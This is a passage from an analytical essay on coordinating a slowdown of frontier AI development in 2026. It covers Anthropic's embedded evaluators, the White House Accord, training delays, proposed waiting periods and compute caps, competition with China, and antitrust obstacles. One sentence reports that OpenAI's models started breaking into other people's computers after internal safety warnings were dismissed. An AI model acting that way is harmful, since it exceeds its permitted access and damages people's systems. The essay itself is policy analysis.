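Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that talks with others, including Hugging Face, had begun. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish.

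METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, the acceleration that a speed limit would have to control. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted this evidence, and it did so.

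Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and any lab would face the same problem, because the evidence most likely to convince a rival may also help the rival go faster. A competitor therefore has to rely on METR's judgment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have judged it differently. Evaluators who worked inside several labs could at least compare what they saw in each without passing the details on.

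Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, raised a more basic objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

The objection is decisive if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, reliable information about a rival can be enough for a lab to cooperate. Even then, one lab's evaluators can't provide information about the others. Anthropic's openness helps its rivals decide whether to trust it, but Anthropic learns nothing about them from being open.

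### The White House Accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump ordered the federal government to use in place of AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the published copy is signed by Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed instead of Altman.

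The Accord is one page long. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include independent board oversight and checks by outside evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company can break it without legal penalty. Basu reports no deadline and summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Because the Accord does not call for a slowdown, Nvidia could sign it less than three weeks after Huang had spoken against slowing down.

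Gan expected no slowdown from the Accord because it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. The text of the agreement makes this conclusion hard to dispute.

The best argument for the Accord is that it makes a stricter agreement easier to reach. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that labs can pace themselves only if each can see fairly soon when another starts to race. Outside evaluators at six companies would make racing much easier to detect than evaluators at one. Gan's model can't capture this benefit because its labs never respond to one another. The Accord also brought in six companies at once, and a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for legal limits.

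The Accord's effect depends largely on what each side thinks it has agreed to. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the administration sees self-policing as the alternative to regulation, the Accord could make a binding rule less likely.

The pledge is a weak precedent because keeping it requires so little. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators 17 days earlier. The pledge may mean more for companies that had made no such promise, but they agreed only to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, who need not get the access that METR has.

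A New York Times report published on the day of the signing, during Altman's speech at an OpenAI event, showed why the quality of that access matters. As Basu describes it, the newspaper reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own organization months before the company's models started breaking into other people's computers. Internal controls had apparently produced the warnings, but an outside evaluator free to publish could have made them harder to ignore.

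### What the labs had done by December

Anthropic went furthest. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described voluntary steps the company had taken toward a proposed law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports two that concern speed:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment.
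- After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though this is probably slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

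In their assessments, Amodei considers the commercial lead that Anthropic puts at risk, while Lifland considers the time that the world gains. A step that puts a company's lead at serious risk and gains the world little time does little to protect the world, but it can still be a good signal, because a company that cared only about winning would not take it.

Outsiders can't yet be sure how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether Anthropic had scheduled a run for November, and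 their confirmation would be more useful to rivals than the announcement.

A third reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why Anthropic might refuse to go further alone. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first at full speed, and 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. Suppose also that the chance would be 95 percent, an invented figure, if everyone slowed down. If q is the probability that the others follow, stopping gives a 95q + 60(1 − q) percent chance of a good outcome, which exceeds 80 percent only when q is above about 57 percent.

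The threshold depends heavily on how much safer a lab thinks it is than its rivals. If Anthropic put the rivals' figure at 75 percent instead of 60, it would need to be only 25 percent sure that they would follow. At most one lab can be the most responsible, but every lab that believes it is will therefore find it harder to stop first.

OpenAI's clearest slowdown was a response to its own incidents. The company had paused some training over the summer, and Gibson reports that in September it delayed Astra's launch to strengthen the model's safeguards. Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which could spare the company some pressure from shareholders. Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect growth. In November it proposed a starting point for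 common safety standards.

Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed the idea of slowing down, but neither appears to have announced a delay of its own by early December. By then two labs had started some research and some releases later than planned, but no two labs had agreed to slow down together.

The questions drawn from the communication experiments show how much the pledges differ:

| Pledge | Parties | How specific | Who can see whether they keep it | Cost of breaking it |
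|---|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | 1,171 employees, no company | Asks for government action, promises none by labs | Nothing to check | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | One company | Employee-like access for a named team | The evaluators, who can publish their conclusions | Reputation |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Kinds of oversight, nothing on speed | Each company's auditors | Reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill |
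| Anthropic's training delay | One company | At least six weeks | Insiders and the evaluators | Reputation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One company | Exact length, but Anthropic decides which models count | Insiders and the evaluators | Little, since it is an experiment |

A single company made the most specific promises, and those with the most parties are the vaguest. None carries its own legal penalty. Anthropic's reputation is worth something to it, because it has recruited many people who chose it for its safety practices. But it dropped its earlier promise to pause and remained a leading lab, so its rivals have reason to doubt that the risk to its reputation would stop it from dropping another.

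### A common speed limit and how to check it

Amodei's proposed law has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a longer version of Anthropic's own waiting period. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

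A waiting period addresses the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. During the wait, researchers have to use the previous model, so progress continues at something like the old rate. Because the rule applies again to every new generation, its effects accumulate, unlike those of a single delay. Lifland gives these median estimates, with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
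|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability. By these estimates, the proposed waiting period would provide less than half a year, so the agency would have to lengthen it considerably or combine it with other measures.

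Exemptions could weaken the rule further. If it covered only models with "significantly" greater capabilities, a lab could make many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. The rule would also need a clear starting date, because companies keep training a model after the first usable version exists. Evaluators with employee-like access could check when researchers first used a new model, if the company's records were complete. They would find it harder to decide whether an engineer had broken the rule by learning something from the new model and then switching back to the old one.

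Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that a lab may use for AI research and development, and Gan's common rule has the same form. An inspector could measure computing power without first judging how dangerous a model is. Lifland is much less enthusiastic about blocking models until their safety catches up with their capabilities, and thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still immature. But a cap requires inspectors to distinguish computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers, and labs would have an incentive to label research as customer use.

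An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, linked the decision to stop to tests for dangerous capabilities. It describes four versions:

1. Pausing is voluntary, and public pressure is the only sanction.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. Developers use a single auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails a set of tests.
4. The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

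By December 2026 the industry had reached the first version at most. The third version would reduce strategic uncertainty the most, since each lab could trust one auditor instead of estimating the honesty of every rival. But it would make each lab's progress depend on the least careful member, because one failed test would stop every lab. That would give the labs a reason to watch one another and share safety methods, but also a reason to lobby for easy tests. The fourth version would remove most of the need for trust, at least among companies the law can reach.

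### Chinese developers

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese companies would keep going. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the danger comes from the most capable system, American labs can hold back the frontier for about that long before a Chinese lab catches up. But American restraint may achieve little, even while the lead lasts, if the danger comes from the least careful developer anywhere.

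If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed American labs by 3.5 to 5 months while Chinese labs kept to their own schedule, it would use up at least 29 percent of a 12-month lead and as much as 83 percent of a 6-month one. The 14-day version would use up much less of the lead but also provide little extra time.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Amodei backs three bills to do so, including one on chip security. Tighter chip controls would lengthen America's lead and allow more time for a slowdown. They might also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win the race rather than end it, which would make a later agreement harder to reach.

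Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead America has, so China would have to take part. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This kind of conditional commitment between countries is less risky to offer from a long lead than a short one, because the country making it loses ground while it waits for an answer.

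The two camps disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If it needs one more year, the companies that signed the Accord could nearly complete it on their own. If it needs a decade, a purely American agreement would fail even if every member kept it. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. The hotline could reduce misunderstandings after an accident, but it doesn't show either country how fast the other is moving.

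### Protection for the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to slow the race because they are ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, and concluded that the industry could not police itself. Anthropic did not delay its listing, and announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

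A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve the leader's position. Amodei presents this as an advantage in his first essay, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To its rivals, a leader's call for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence of good faith. Slowing down alone, as Anthropic did for six weeks, is stronger evidence.

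Which companies a rule burdens most depends on its design. A waiting period that covers only models beyond the existing frontier would bind the leader first, while companies behind it could use their newest models immediately and catch up. This would shrink the lead instead of protecting it, which answers the critics but gives the leader a reason to oppose the rule. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would burden small companies most.

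Amodei defends staying in front by arguing that a leader can get the rest of the industry to improve its safety practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-lab example, this raises the payoff of the lab that invests alone. Mowshowitz likes the effect but doubts that it justifies staying in front, because Anthropic has to race to do so, which pushes the others to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

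### Antitrust law

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause in building AI could look like such an agreement. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. It recommends that policymakers provide clearer protection.

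Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can structure safety talks without one. Altman also thought that labs did not need an exemption first. People disagree partly because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. A promise among competitors to delay products for three months restricts output, so it is much more likely to need legal cover than sharing a method for testing models, which does not. An exemption broad enough to cover such a delay could also protect talks about prices or customers, so a narrow one, with a government official in the room, would carry less risk.

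Uncertainty about the law can harm coordination even if no court would object. The experiments on communication suggest that labs need to say exactly what they will do and hear the same from the others, but lawyers who fear a lawsuit will advise them to be vague. A company that never wanted to slow down can also blame the law for not doing so, and its rivals cannot tell whether the excuse is sincere.

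Labs can avoid an explicit agreement if each announces its own policy. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. But if every lab made only this offer, all of them could keep racing without breaking their word while each waited for the others to begin. They would still need a common starting date and somebody to confirm that all had stopped. If a government set the date and appointed the inspectors, the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with their competitors.
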